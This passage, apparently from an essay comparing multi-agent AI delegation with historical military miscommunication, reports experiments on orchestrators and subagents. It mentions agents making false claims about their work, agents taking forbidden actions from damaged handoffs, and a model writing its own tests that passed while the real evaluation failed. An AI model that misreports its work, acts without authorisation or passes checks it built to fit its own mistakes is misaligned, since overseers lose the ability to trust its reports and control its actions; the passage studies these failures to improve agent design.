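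The researchers then instructed subagents to report every page they could not open. On the growth figures, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35 to 44 percent when it had to delegate everything, still well below the 89 percent it had scored working alone. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of another model, gpt-oss-120b, from 73 to 64 percent. Telling subagents to report problems evidently isn't enough if the orchestrator uses the reports poorly.

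Orchestrators also sometimes distrusted correct reports. One subagent correctly answered that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator remembered the date as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators very rarely rejected correct answers outright. More often they sent out the same question again, which happened after about 9 percent of correct answers on recent subjects. Repeating the question wastes effort, but officials in Washington would have benefited from some of that suspicion in 1941.

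### What agents lack and what they could use

None of these experiments found anything like Nolan's contempt for Lucan or Lucan's feud with Cardigan. An agent has no career to protect when it explains a failure, but its account can still be wrong, as the false claims to have held back show. Lost messages also matter less between programs because the sender usually gets an error at once, whereas Beatty's staff apparently didn't know that the battleships had missed his signal at Jutland.

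An orchestrator can attach the original order to every handoff, which few of the historical commanders could do. This may be the most useful of the agents' advantages. Zeng's briefs came to fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per relay, so the original would have added little to each message, and it would have let the last agent discover the planted name. Sun and colleagues' experiment came closest to testing this, because its repaired handoffs contained the original condition in full. Attaching everything would defeat the purpose of delegation, which is to keep each agent's text short, but the user's request and any conditions on the work are usually a small part of the full text.

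A subagent could also get a question answered in seconds if the developers let it write back, whereas Lucan might have needed half an hour to get an answer from Raglan. Models rarely produce clarifying questions unprompted, so developers would probably have to require them, just as armies require confirmation briefs.

Software can keep a complete record of what each agent sent, received and did. Nobody wrote down Meade's first order to Sickles, and historians still depend on Lucan's account of where Nolan pointed. Srivastava and colleagues went through the records of 287 builds and could often find where a build went wrong. Such a record doesn't establish how a model interpreted an instruction, though the model's written reasoning sometimes gives a clue.

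### Restating a task before starting it

None of these experiments had a subagent restate its task to the orchestrator before starting work, so they don't show whether a confirmation brief would help agents, or how often an orchestrator would notice a mistake in one.

The nearest test is in another part of Sun and colleagues' study, which left the 64 damaged handoffs unchanged but told the receiving agent to check for authorisation before acting. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, and a stricter instruction reduced it to zero. This precaution is easy and effective, but it covers only one kind of condition, and somebody has to know in advance that the condition matters. The handoffs also remained damaged, so other agents that used them without the same instruction could still take forbidden actions.

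When an agent checks its own work, the check can confirm its mistake. In AppSci-Bench, GPT-5.5 was building an assistant for a bank and wrongly assumed that the assistant could not look up customers by email address. It wrote its own tests, one of which rewarded the assistant for refusing such lookups. The assistant eventually got full marks on these tests, but then succeeded in only 5 of the 97 cases in a trial of the real evaluation. The agent's own tests could not have exposed the false assumption, although it didn't cause all of those failures.

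A restatement therefore has to go to someone who knows the original order, and the agent one step up may not. If the subagent had told GPT-5, "I am to find out when Lord Huron's song came out," GPT-5 would presumably have confirmed this, because it had made the mistake itself. Only the user, or an agent that could see the user's request, could have replied that *The Night We Met* was a book.
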